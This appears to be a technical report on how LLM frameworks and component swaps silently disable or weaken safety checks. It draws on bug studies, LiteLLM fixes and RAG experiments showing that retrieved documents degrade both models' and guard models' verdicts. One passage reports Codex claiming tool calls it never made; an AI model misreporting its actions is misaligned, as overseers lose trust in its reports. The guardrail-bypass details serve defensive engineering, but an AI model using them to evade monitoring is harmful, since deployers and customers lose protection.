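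The shop can also keep answering questions while blocking only the actions that could do lasting harm:

```
before each tool call:
    if the guard model is failing and the tool sends, pays or deletes:
        return "Unavailable at the moment. Offer to pass this to staff."
    otherwise:
        run the tool
```

With this code in a `wrap_tool_call` hook, customers could still ask about their parcels during an outage, but refunds would wait. The hook must detect that the guard model is failing before the final answer exists, for instance by checking a record of the last few calls. The shop should test this code by disconnecting the guard model, since the code may otherwise run for the first time during a real outage.

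A design that lets some answers through unchecked should record which ones. LiteLLM's general interface logs each bypass at the most serious log level, with an identifier for the call. For Prisma AIRS, LiteLLM adds `:unscanned` to the check's name in a response header. If the shop has stored its conversations, it can use these records to find the missed answers, check them once the guard model recovers, and contact any customer who received something harmful.

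## Framework bugs and upgrades that drop a setting without warning

A bug in the framework may not produce an error, whereas the application receives one when a guard model's server is down, even if nobody reads it. The shop can have correct settings and a working guard model and still send unchecked answers because the framework lost a setting or never called the check. An upgrade can have the same effect, as can a version too old to support an option.

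### How often frameworks ignore a setting

The most relevant figures come from a study by Zhang and colleagues of 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen (a Microsoft framework for conversations between agents) and SmolAgents (a Hugging Face framework whose agents act by writing code). They collected closed bug reports from each project's GitHub repository, newest first, and kept those linked to a code change. By August 2025 they had 820 reports, 419 of them from LangChain. To keep LangChain from dominating, they used a random sample of 100 of its reports, leaving 501 to read. They then discarded duplicates, reports of several bugs at once, and fixes that affected only test code or peripheral tools.

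Two researchers independently labelled each remaining bug with its symptom, its cause and the affected part of the framework. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), averaged 0.68 at first. It stayed above 0.89 after they discussed their disagreements and refined the categories.

| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or error message | 222 | 54.3% |
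| Failure to start | 47 | 11.5% |
| Unexpected output | 41 | 10.0% |
| Unexpected intermediate state | 29 | 7.1% |
| Unexpected execution sequence | 20 | 4.9% |
| User configuration ignored | 14 | 3.4% |
| Incomplete or incorrect trace | 12 | 2.9% |
| Slow or unresponsive | 9 | 2.2% |
| Other | 15 | 3.7% |

The first two symptoms, which account for about two-thirds of the bugs, are hard for users to miss. In the 14 bugs with ignored configuration, the framework by definition drops a setting without warning. In one of them, a user set `num_gpu=4` to run a LangChain component on GPUs, but all the computation ran on the CPU.

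Two other categories matter for safety checks. An unexpected execution sequence can skip a step, as in an AutoGen workflow with several loops that ended before any agent had run. A bug like this could also skip a safety check. A faulty trace makes such problems harder to discover. One AutoGen log omitted the list of tools available to the model, so a reader could not tell what the agent had been able to do. Together, the three categories contain 46 bugs, or 11 percent.

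Only 181 of the fixes, 44 percent, included a test. Excluding fixes for documentation bugs, none of which included a test, the share was 51 percent. The infrastructure layer, which runs the loop and monitors it, had the lowest share, at 31 percent. Without a test, a later change can bring a bug back, and developers may not notice for a long time if the bug produces no error.

An earlier study by Xue and colleagues (2025) examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that 31.8 percent of bugs caused crashes and 30.7 percent caused incorrect functionality. Incorrect functionality could include ignored settings, but Xue and colleagues did not count those separately, so comparing the two studies can't show whether ignored settings have become more common.

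Bugs in applications built on frameworks look similar. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 posts and code samples from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums. In 1.6 percent of the Stack Overflow bugs and 5.6 percent of the GitHub bugs, the agent failed at a task without logging the failure, which they call a "silent fail". Developers caused 8.0 percent of the Stack Overflow bugs and 4.7 percent of the GitHub bugs by leaving out an optional value, which often led to an unexpected default.

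These percentages don't measure how often safety checks fail silently. Few of the bugs described in the studies concern safety checks, and all the samples depend on somebody noticing a problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude silent and unreported failures, and say they aimed to classify bugs rather than estimate how common each type is. Researchers may also filter out reports that attract little attention. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) started with 6,365 LangChain bug reports. Of these, 5,308 could involve a model call, but only 545 of those had enough community engagement to be included. The paper also describes failures that are hard to detect because the agent's reply is fluent and self-consistent.

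The true share of silent bugs is therefore probably higher than 3.4 percent, and bugs that disable safety checks may be among the least reported. Idle graphics processors make a program noticeably slow, but when a filter stops running, the assistant gets slightly faster and refuses less often, which few people would report as a bug.

### How a parameter gets lost

A setting often passes through several functions before it takes effect. The agent passes it to a connector, the connector to a client library, and the library to the provider. If any function doesn't pass it on, the setting has no effect. Zhang and colleagues call this missing parameter forwarding and attribute ten bugs to it, 2.4 percent of their sample. They note that it rarely triggers an explicit error.

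```
function run_agent(message, check_level = "basic"):
    return call_model(message)               # check_level is missing here

function call_model(message, check_level = "basic"):
    ...

run_agent(message, check_level = "strict")   # runs with "basic"
```

Every line here is valid. The developer asks for strict checking and `run_agent` accepts the setting, but `call_model` never receives it and uses its own default. If `call_model` had no default, the program would stop immediately with a missing-argument error.

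The default also determines whether anyone notices a dropped setting. When LangChain failed to forward `allow_dangerous_requests`, the bug was obvious because the default blocked the tools. If the default had allowed everything and a developer had tried to turn the permission off, the same bug would have silently left it on.

The OpenAI Agents SDK had a bug that dropped safety-check settings from requests sent through LiteLLM. The SDK's `extra_body` setting adds fields to a request, such as the names of the checks that a LiteLLM gateway should run. A user put a list containing a moderation check there, then found that the request the gateway received had the model's name and the messages but no list of checks. The SDK's LiteLLM connector had accepted `extra_body` but left it out of the call.

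The fix copies the contents of `extra_body` into the call only when the value is a dictionary (a set of named fields), and adds a test for this. A developer who supplied the value in another form would apparently still lose it without an error. An organization can avoid depending on this chain for an essential check by having the gateway run that check on every request.

### LiteLLM pull request 23774

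A bug that LiteLLM fixed in March 2026 did not involve the application at all. It affected checks that an administrator had tied to a particular model. For the shop, a shortened configuration might look like this:

```
model_list:
  - model_name: support-model
    litellm_params:
      model: provider-a/model-x
      guardrails: ["answer-check"]

guardrails:
  - guardrail_name: "answer-check"
    litellm_params:
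      mode: "post_call"
```

With this configuration, a request should go through four steps:

1. The application sends a request for `support-model`. It names no checks, because the administrator has already tied one to the model.
2. The gateway forwards the request and receives the model's answer.
3. The gateway merges the model's checks into the request's own list of checks.
4. The gateway runs every `post_call` check on that list.

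LiteLLM had separate code for streamed and ordinary answers, and the code for ordinary answers left out step 3. In simplified form:

```
function after_streamed_answer(request, model, answer):
    request.checks = request.checks + model.checks
    run_checks(request.checks, answer)

function after_ordinary_answer(request, model, answer):
    run_checks(request.checks, answer)       # model.checks never added
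```

In the shop's case, `run_checks` would receive an empty list for an ordinary answer and run no checks. Many requests through a gateway have no checks, so the code would not treat an empty list as an error. Checks that the application named in the request, or that the gateway ran on all traffic, did not depend on the merge and should still have worked.

The bug was easy to miss because it didn't affect streamed answers, which are usually harder to check. An administrator who tested the configuration in a streaming chat window would have seen the check block a bad answer, but a nightly job that drafted email replies without streaming would have produced unchecked drafts. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's *v1.74.9-stable*, the release that introduced checks for individual models, also uses `post_call`, so anyone who copied it into an affected version had no check on non-streamed answers.

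CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* (2026) records the change as merged, and its title states the bug. LiteLLM's release notes for *v1.83.3-stable*, dated 4 April 2026, are less clear. They list the change as "Model-level guardrails on non-streaming post-call", one of 288 changes by their own count. An administrator could easily mistake this for a new feature and never learn that earlier answers had gone unchecked.

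The same feature had further bugs. CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): merge model-level guardrails before pre_call_hook* lists a later proposal to add the merge before the model call as well. LiteLLM's *v1.88.3* then fixed the opposite fault, in which checks tied to a model ran their pre-call hook more than once. Running a check twice is much safer than not running it, but a company that pays per guard-model call would pay twice, and its customers would wait longer. These repeated corrections suggest that the code did the merge in several places. A single function that every path had to use would be easier to keep correct.

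### A check that applied the wrong rules

A framework can also run a check with the wrong information. LiteLLM connects to the safety checks in Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. Each request to these checks labels the text as input or output, and customers often set different rules for the two. For example, a shop might hide personal names only in the model's answers.

According to shivamrawat1's *fix(bedrock_guardrails)*, one function in the connector always used the label `INPUT`, even for answers. Bedrock would apply its input rules to an answer containing another customer's name, and those rules might permit it. This bug is harder to find than a check that never runs, because the logs contain a call to the check and a valid verdict. To find it, a tester would need text that the output rules block but the input rules allow.

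The release notes for LiteLLM v1.83.3 include a fix for a bug in failure reporting. When the custom logger was not initialised, LiteLLM silently skipped failure callbacks, which are functions that run after a failed request, for example to record it. A team that relied on these callbacks for alerts could have taken the lack of alerts to mean that no requests had failed.

### Versions that accept an option and ignore it

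Developers often copy settings from current documentation into an application that runs an older version. If the old version rejects unknown settings, they find out immediately. Otherwise, the setting remains in the file and does nothing.

Fiddler documents that its check in LiteLLM's gateway requires LiteLLM 1.91.0 or later, because older versions accept all the settings but silently ignore some. These include `fail_on_error`, which determines what happens to a request when the check fails. An administrator running an older version could set it to `true` and, after reading the current manual, expect failures to block requests, even though the setting has no effect.

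Several other changes affect what the same configuration does:

| LiteLLM version | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1.83.3 (stable) | Checks tied to a model run on ordinary answers |
| 1.87.0 | A request blocked by Fiddler's check returns status 400 instead of 500 |
| 1.91.0 | `fail_on_error` takes effect |
| 1.97.0 | Tool results reach Fiddler's check |
| 1.103.0 | Earlier tool calls in Anthropic-format conversations reach Fiddler's check before the model call |

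A 500 status code means a server error, and many programs automatically retry after one. Before version 1.87.0, such a program might have resent a blocked message several times.

A later release may lack a fix that an earlier one contains, because projects often maintain an older line alongside the new one. The fix in the last row is in 1.103.0 but not in 1.102.4, which came out later. An administrator who installed the most recently published package could have missed the fix.

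Fiddler recommends pinning the version, or telling the installer to use one exact release. Islam and colleagues recommend tools that lock the version of every package in an application. They note that LlamaIndex released more than 140 versions in 2024, or about one every two and a half days. Without pinning, two servers installed a week apart may treat the same safety settings differently. But pinning also keeps the bugs. A team that had pinned LiteLLM to a version before the March 2026 fix would still have unchecked answers until someone changed the pin.

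### Changes that an upgrade makes by itself

Some upgrade problems are obvious because the application won't start. Fiddler reports that certain LiteLLM versions fail to start with a newer release of FastAPI, a web library, because FastAPI had removed an internal function that LiteLLM used. Zhang and colleagues found that 30 of their 47 startup failures were import errors, often caused by missing packages or version conflicts. These failures are annoying but relatively safe, since an application that can't start can't answer customers without its safety checks.

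LiteLLM can keep settings in a database, and according to its v1.83.3 release notes, that version restored fields for tool servers that an automatic database update had dropped. Comparing the configuration file before and after an upgrade would not reveal such a loss. The notes also list a fix for loading the paid Enterprise version's hooks in a Docker image that runs without administrator rights. An organisation that had switched to this image may have lost those hooks without changing its settings.

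An upgrade can also change where requests go. LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* reports that LiteLLM had silently reclassified some Azure models and sent their requests to the wrong route. The release also removes wildcard entries such as `bedrock/*` from the default list of models. If the shop had a script that fetched this list and tested the checks on every entry, the script would skip the wildcard entries after the upgrade and could still report success.

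Moving to a new major version often means rebuilding part of the application. For example, a developer who moves an old agent to LangChain 1.0's new design has to reattach any checks that depended on the old design. If the developer forgets a check, the new agent still starts and answers normally.

Keeping older components after an upgrade is also risky. Zhang and colleagues adapted an AutoGen bug to LangChain 1.2.7 and found that `InMemoryChatMessageHistory`, a class for storing conversations, lost the details of tool calls when it saved the model's messages. The maintainers acknowledged the problem but suggested moving to LangGraph's newer memory components instead of fixing the class. If the shop's developers kept the class, a check that read the saved conversation might find the assistant's words but no record of its request to send an email.

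The researchers tried 35 bugs in this way and, for 16 of them (46 percent), found the same or a related fault in at least one other framework. They chose some of the bugs because they involved features common to several frameworks, so the rate for bugs in general may be lower. A known bug in one framework is still a good starting point for testing another.

### Documentation that no longer matches the code

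Documentation faults caused 51 of the 409 bugs, or 12 percent. Of these, 32 were incorrect examples, 10 were missing constraints and 9 were outdated descriptions. Incorrect examples are a particular problem for safety checks because developers tend to copy the whole block, including settings they don't understand.

LiteLLM's documentation still contains two formats for declaring checks. The older format, from the beta *Guardrails*, puts them under `litellm_settings` and connects each one to a list of callbacks. The current format has a separate `guardrails` section and gives each check a mode. A developer who finds the older instructions has to find out whether the installed version still reads that format.

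The release notes for v1.74.9 suggest attaching a check to a hosted model to prevent personal data from being sent to it, but the sample configuration uses a `post_call` check, which runs after the data has been sent. An administrator who wanted this protection could attach the check where the sample does, but would have to change the mode to `pre_call`.

Missing documentation can also lead an application to send data to a company its developers didn't expect. In one CrewAI bug, developers had configured models from other providers, but the planning feature silently called OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They discovered this because they had no OpenAI key and the call failed. If the shop had an OpenAI key on its server for another purpose, the call would presumably have succeeded, and planning data could have gone to a provider the shop had not chosen for this application.

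### What types and validation can catch

Frameworks have two common checks that each catch some of the faults above before an application handles real requests. Typed connections, like Haystack's, compare the types of connected components, and configuration validation compares settings with a list of permitted names and values.

| Fault | Typed connections | Configuration validation |
|---|---|---|
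| An upgrade changes a filter's output from text to a message object | Yes | No |
| A developer forgets to reattach a filter | No, if the remaining parts still fit | Only if the settings must include that filter |
| The installed version does not know an option | No | Yes, if it rejects unknown names |
| A setting has the wrong form | No | Yes |
| A function does not forward an optional parameter | No | No |
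| One code path omits the merge step | No | No |
| The connector labels an answer as input | No | No |

Strict validation would have solved the problem with `fail_on_error`. An older LiteLLM version that rejected unknown names would have refused to start, and the administrator would have known to upgrade. The code for this is short:

```
for name in settings:
    if name is not in supported_settings:
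        stop("Unknown setting: " + name)
```

Fiddler's lenient validation of its settings can turn off a check. To enable the check for personal data, an administrator must write `enabled: true` inside the entry for `pii`. The shorter `pii: true` looks reasonable but enables nothing. If the file lists any check, only those explicitly enabled will run. An administrator who adds an entry to tighten the check for secrets therefore turns off the one for personal data, unless the file also enables it. Fiddler also replaces an invalid timeout with the default instead of reporting it.

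Strictness causes problems because frameworks have to pass on settings they don't recognize. LiteLLM sends Fiddler's options in a field for provider-specific parameters, and only Fiddler can check which of them are valid. LangChain's connector for OpenAI models has a similar conflict. SemanticDiff's *docs(openai): add comprehensive documentation and examples* contains a LangChain change that explains why users got an error when they added a custom parameter called `ttl` through `model_kwargs`. It also documents `extra_body` for passing such parameters to compatible servers. The error was inconvenient, but it showed users that the parameter had not worked. With `extra_body`, the server may use, reject or ignore an unfamiliar field.

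Validation can't catch a bug in how the framework handles correct settings. Judging by its title, CodSpeed's *fix(guardrails): use plural key in get_disable_global_guardrail* corrects a LiteLLM function that looked for the singular form of a setting's name instead of the plural. A validator could have accepted the plural name in the user's file while the function still looked for the singular.

More precise types could prevent some of these internal mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend typed interfaces that make the assumptions between components explicit. In LiteLLM's case, the merge step could produce a special type of request, and the function that runs checks could accept only that type:

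```
function merge_checks(request, model) -> MergedRequest
function run_checks(request: MergedRequest, answer)
```

The faulty path passed an unmerged request to `run_checks`, so a type checker would have reported an error before release. Separate types for customer messages and model answers could also have let the Bedrock connector choose the right label automatically. Python doesn't normally enforce types when a program runs, so the developers would have to run a type checker on every change. A type checker also can't detect a merge function that has the right name but returns an empty list.

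## How replacing a model, retriever or filter changes safety

Replacing one working component with another can make an application less safe even when the framework has no bug. The shared interface ensures only that the application can call the new component. A new model may ignore instructions that the old one followed, or make mistakes that the guard model does not detect. The application will still start normally and probably give sensible answers to routine questions, such as one about a late parcel.

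### System messages that a new model ignores

Developers usually put their standing instructions, including safety rules, in system messages. An application may send several of these, for example because different parts of its code each add one:

```
system_messages = [
    "Never reveal another customer's details.",
    "Never promise a refund without staff approval.",
    "Answer in the customer's language.",
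]
```

AutoGen issue 6116 reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash followed only the last message in such lists. With the list above, the assistant would answer a German customer in German but ignore the rules on privacy and refunds. A developer trying out the new model would see fluent German replies and no error.

Anthropic's interface had a related problem, but developers found out because it rejected requests with several system messages. The fix merges the messages into one for both providers and is dated 28 March 2025 in GitLink's *Commit Graph*, a copy of AutoGen's change history.

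For Gemini, the code that Zhang and colleagues reproduce merges the messages only if the model's name begins with "gemini-". If an application reached the same model through a gateway, under a name such as `support-model`, its messages apparently would not have been merged. Elsewhere in its code, AutoGen also guessed a model's family from the start of its name. According to GitLink, this worked for `gpt-4o` but not for names like `codestral-latest`, so a change in April 2025 let developers state the family themselves.

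Applications that don't use AutoGen can have the same problem. In *Multiple system prompt messages not supported by Gemini OpenAI compatibility*, MasihS describes an application that inserted retrieved text as a new system message in the middle of a conversation. With Gemini, only the latest system message took effect, so each search replaced the main instructions with the retrieved text. If the shop's assistant worked this way, its safety rules would stop applying the first time it retrieved a help page.

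Some software changes the message's role instead. Latitude's platform turns later system messages into user messages when the model is Google's, according to the company's *System messages must be at the beginning of the conversation*. The text still reaches the model, but the model may treat the shop's rule as something the customer wrote.

Merging messages can also expose background information to users. In *Dangerous assistant turn merging with Gemini*, a voice assistant developer reports that after a switch to Gemini 3 Flash, the connector merged neighbouring messages with the same role. Some contained background information that the application had inserted for the model, and the assistant occasionally read it aloud, especially after a tool error.

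The University of San Francisco course note *System Prompts in LLMs and Their Treatment* (2025) recommends combining all instructions into one system message, with the most critical first. This is easy to do and avoids depending on how each provider handles multiple system messages.

### Bugs that appear only with certain model responses

Of the 409 framework bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied, 48 came from a mismatch between the framework and a model or its interface. In 25 of these, the framework sent something the model couldn't handle, and in 19 it failed to process what the model returned. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 streamed tool calls in pieces and left the tool's name and identifier out of the later pieces, so LangChain failed to join them. A safety check that read such a tool call might have received only part of its arguments. The layer for models and their adapters had the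 most bugs, 101, but only 47 percent of the fixes there included a test.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* looks more closely at failures that occur only when a model responds in a particular way and the surrounding software handles the response badly. It identifies 255 such bugs in LangChain, CrewAI and two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini-CLI:

| Project | Silent errors | Crashes | Other | Total |
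|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 56 | 2 | 24 | 82 |
| Gemini-CLI | 33 | 23 | 34 | 90 |
| LangChain | 5 | 37 | 5 | 47 |
| CrewAI | 14 | 9 | 13 | 36 |
| All four | 108 | 71 | 76 | 255 |

Most of the LangChain bugs in the study are crashes. In one, a user connected flan-t5-xl, a small open model, to an agent that expected structured text. The model replied with an ordinary greeting, and LangChain stopped with an error because it could not parse the reply. The study found few silent errors in LangChain, but this is only weak evidence that they are rare, because the study includes only bugs that somebody noticed and discussed.

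In one silent error, Codex reported that it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the software had no record of the calls. A replacement model in the shop might similarly tell a customer that it had sent an email when it had never called the email tool. Requiring human approval for tool calls would not help, because there would be no call to approve.

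The study also finds disagreement about who should fix such bugs. Users often ask for a safeguard in the software around the model, while that software's developers may blame the model. A team that finds such a bug after replacing its model may therefore have to write its own check or go back to the old model.

### Models that the developer did not choose

Part of an application can use a different model even though nobody has edited the line of code that names the model. The CrewAI planning bug described earlier, issue 2647, is an example. A March 2025 log in the CrewAI forum thread *Hierarchical Crews. Manager Agent requires OpenAI* shows a call to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini that the user had not asked for. Setting a separate parameter, `planning_llm`, solved the problem.

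Another CrewAI user moved the model setting from an agent to the crew, the object that groups the agents. The crew did not support that setting. According to *Specifying LLM in Crew Does Not Work For Me*, CrewAI ignored it without an error and used gpt-4o-mini, and the user wished CrewAI had shown a message.

Other libraries have similar defaults. 4D's *Tech Tip* (2026) explains that the company's AIKit library sends the name gpt-4o-mini when a developer doesn't specify a model. This works with OpenAI but causes problems with other providers, which do not offer a model by that name. If a call using the default succeeds, the shop may have tested one model's refusals while a second model does part of the work. Listing every model name in a trace is a quick way to check for this, provided the trace is complete.

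Fallback and routing change the model on purpose. With fallback, the application or gateway keeps the assistant running by sending a request to a second model when the first is busy or unavailable. With routing, it saves money by choosing a model for each request, perhaps a cheap one for short questions and a stronger one for difficult ones. The shop's safety then depends on every model that might receive a request, including one that answers customers for only a few hours a year.

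The checks may not run on a request sent to the second model. As described earlier, the AISIX gateway does not run a model's own checks on requests addressed to a group that contains the model. If a gateway treats a provider's block as an ordinary error, it will send the same text to another provider, whose checks may let it through. Fallback rules should therefore distinguish a provider that is down from one that has rejected a request.

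### How retrieved documents change a model's answers

A retriever changes the text the model reads. Most evidence on its effect comes from experiments that compare a model with and without retrieved documents, rather than different retrievers.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds retrieved documents to a model's input. For each question, they retrieved five paragraphs from about 20 million in the English Wikipedia using BM25, a standard word-matching method. They told the models to answer only from these paragraphs and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with RAG. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the questions without documents and to 9.2 percent with them.

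One might suspect that the models simply repeated dangerous passages. To test this, An and colleagues had two models judge the documents, and counted a set as unsafe if both judges flagged at least one of its five paragraphs. Only 5.3 percent of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
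| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Safe documents made some models much less safe but had little effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zephyr was already so unsafe that the documents made little difference. Gemma's low figures are misleading because it was poor at using documents. It answered only 42.5 percent of harmless questions correctly and refused 22.2 percent.

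An and colleagues found that a single document was enough to change a model's behaviour, and that safe documents led to harmful answers in two ways. Sometimes the model put the information to a new use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its training, despite being instructed to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not carry over well to summarising sources.

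A later experiment separates the possible causes more cleanly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five open models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. They chose the documents in advance, so a retriever's mistakes could not affect the result. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer that the researchers had taken from Wikipedia:

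| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The researchers also used three guard models to judge whether answers were harmful, regardless of accuracy. All five models gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, three models fell back to roughly their original rate or below, Phi stayed slightly above its original rate, and Qwen remained clearly worse. Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. When it had documents on the same topic, it said they did not contain the information but listed steps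 anyway.

This partly contradicts An and colleagues. In both experiments, documents that contain a harmful answer make that answer much more likely, but the effect of safe documents seems to depend heavily on the model. An and colleagues may also have overestimated the effect of safe documents, because they counted a document as safe unless both of their judges flagged it. Neither experiment covers the large commercial models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms.

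The result for unrelated documents may matter most to the shop. Models were safest when given these documents, partly because they often declined for lack of information rather than because the request was harmful. An assistant with a poor retriever can look safe for the same reason. If the shop installs a better retriever, the assistant may find the missing information and answer the harmful request. For example, a shop that sells cleaning products may have safety sheets that explain which mixtures release poisonous gas.

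### How retrieved documents change a guard model's verdict

Guard models are language models too, and retrieved text can affect their verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were instructed to act as guards. Each guard judged 6,795 harmful questions, once alone and once with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The passages did not change what the user was asking, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

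On average, the verdict changed for 10.9 percent of the questions, and 72 percent of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, on 24 percent of the questions. The researchers then had the guards judge about 54,000 answers from eight models. Adding the documents to the question changed 8.4 percent of the verdicts. The researchers checked a sample of 150 changes by hand and found that 64 percent were for the worse.

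A guard model's stability can depend on whether it checks questions or answers. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on questions but the least stable on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers. A company that moves its guard model from checking customers' messages to checking the assistant's answers should therefore test it again.

She and colleagues also replaced the retriever. With Contriever, which compares meanings rather than words, fewer verdicts on questions changed for every guard, but many still did. A single passage produced most of the effect, and even random passages changed some verdicts. On 1,569 harmless questions of a kind that guards often block by mistake, about two-thirds of the changes corrected an error. Encyclopaedia text seems to make guards more likely to answer "safe", which reduces false alarms but also makes them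 miss more harmful requests.

Neither remedy the researchers tried solved the problem. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the number of verdict changes in most cases, but for four of the five guards judging questions, a larger share of the remaining changes was for the worse. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced changes by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. With the same setting, GPT-oss-20B reached its output limit before giving a verdict in around 20 percent of cases. An application that lets content through when it can't read the guard's verdict would have released all of those cases unchecked.

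These results complicate the earlier advice on where to put a check. A router placed after Haystack's prompt builder may catch a tampered help page, but the retrieved passages may also cause it to miss a harmful question. The shop could instead check the customer's question and the documents separately, which requires a second guard-model call. The shop's own guard model receives only the final answer, so the passages cannot distract it directly, but it still judges answers that the passages have influenced.

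### Replacing the guard model

Two guard models can both return a verdict of safe or unsafe but base it on different categories of harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three guard models on the same set of answers. Llama Guard 3 uses a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group. ShieldGemma, from Google, has four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

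Overall, they flagged similar shares of the answers, but the shares differed greatly by subject:

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
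| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

These figures are shares of answers flagged, not accuracy, and a higher figure may include more false alarms. A shop that replaced Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma would lose almost all its flags on fraud, which is probably a greater worry for a shop than chemical weapons. If it looked only at the bottom row, it would expect a slightly stricter filter. Agreement on individual answers (Cohen's kappa) was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma.

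Llama Guard replies with the word "safe" or "unsafe", while ShieldGemma gives a probability for each policy. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as unsafe if any of the four probabilities exceeded 0.5. An answer whose highest probability is 0.4 would pass at that threshold but not at 0.3. A threshold that suits one guard model may be wrong for another, because the two may assign quite different probabilities to the same answer.

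Replacing the guard model can even disable the check. LangChain's sample code searches for "UNSAFE" in capitals, but Llama Guard outputs "unsafe" in lower case. If the shop used Llama Guard in that sample without changing the test, it would pay for a guard call on every answer, and no answer would be blocked.

A filter's results also depend on the prompt around the text, as the experiment with instructions to ignore documents showed, and on the language of the conversation. *RAG-Safety-Bench* is entirely in English, so a shop with Turkish customers can't use its figures to estimate how often a guard model will recognise a harmful answer in Turkish. The shop would have to test that with Turkish examples.

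### How the model and the filter combine

Let *h* be the share of a model's answers that are harmful, and *c* the share of those that the filter catches. The share of all answers that are harmful and reach a customer is then

h × (1 − c)

The following numbers are invented:

| | h | c | Harmful answers that get through | Per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5% | 90% | 0.05% | 500 |
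| New model, filter works as well as before | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| New model, filter catches less | 5% | 70% | 1.5% | 15,000 |

In the second row, the new model with the filter lets through as many harmful answers as the old model would with no filter. To get back to 0.05 percent, the shop would need a filter that catches 99 percent of harmful answers.

The third row is realistic in that the catch rate depends on both the model and the filter. The new model may make different mistakes or phrase them differently. She and colleagues found that the stability of a guard's verdicts also depends on which model wrote the answers. Answers from Gemma-7B produced the fewest changed verdicts in Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the most in GPT-oss-20B. They did not measure catch rates for each pair, so their results don't show how far *c* might drop.

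The percentages from the experiments above can't be used as *h*, because every question in those experiments was harmful. If one message in a hundred asked the shop's assistant for something harmful and all its other answers were harmless, Llama-3-8B's rates of 0.3 and 9.2 percent would give an *h* of 0.003 and 0.092 percent. The ratio between the two would stay the same.

The formula also shows why a rarely used fallback model deserves testing. Suppose that 95 percent of requests go to the old model in the first row and 5 percent to the new model in the third:

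0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 1.5% = 0.0475% + 0.075% = 0.1225%

The fallback model handles one request in twenty but accounts for about 61 percent of the harmful answers that get through.

### Replacing parts to improve safety

Replacing a component can also improve safety. In tests by An and colleagues, Mistral-7B v0.3 gave unsafe answers to 35 percent of harmful questions when given safe documents, compared with 0.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a shared interface, a deployer could switch from one to the other by editing a line. A deployer can also add a second guard model for fraud without retraining anything, or return to the previous model if a new one turns out worse. Being able to make these changes quickly is a safety advantage for a deployer who has just discovered a serious weakness.

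To benefit from it, the shop has to know which component is better for its own application, and a general ranking may not show this. An and colleagues found that models' safety rankings with and without documents were mostly similar. But in the later experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Qwen was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer or covered the same topic. A shop that chose Qwen based on its ranking without documents would have got the wrong model for an assistant with a retriever.

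After a replacement, the shop should therefore rerun its safety tests on the complete application, with particular attention to whatever the new part can affect:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| Main model | Whether it follows every system message; harmful answers and wrong tool calls; the filter's catch rate and false alarms on the new model's answers |
| Fallback or routing rule | The same for each model that can receive a request; which checks run on each route; what happens after a provider blocks a request |
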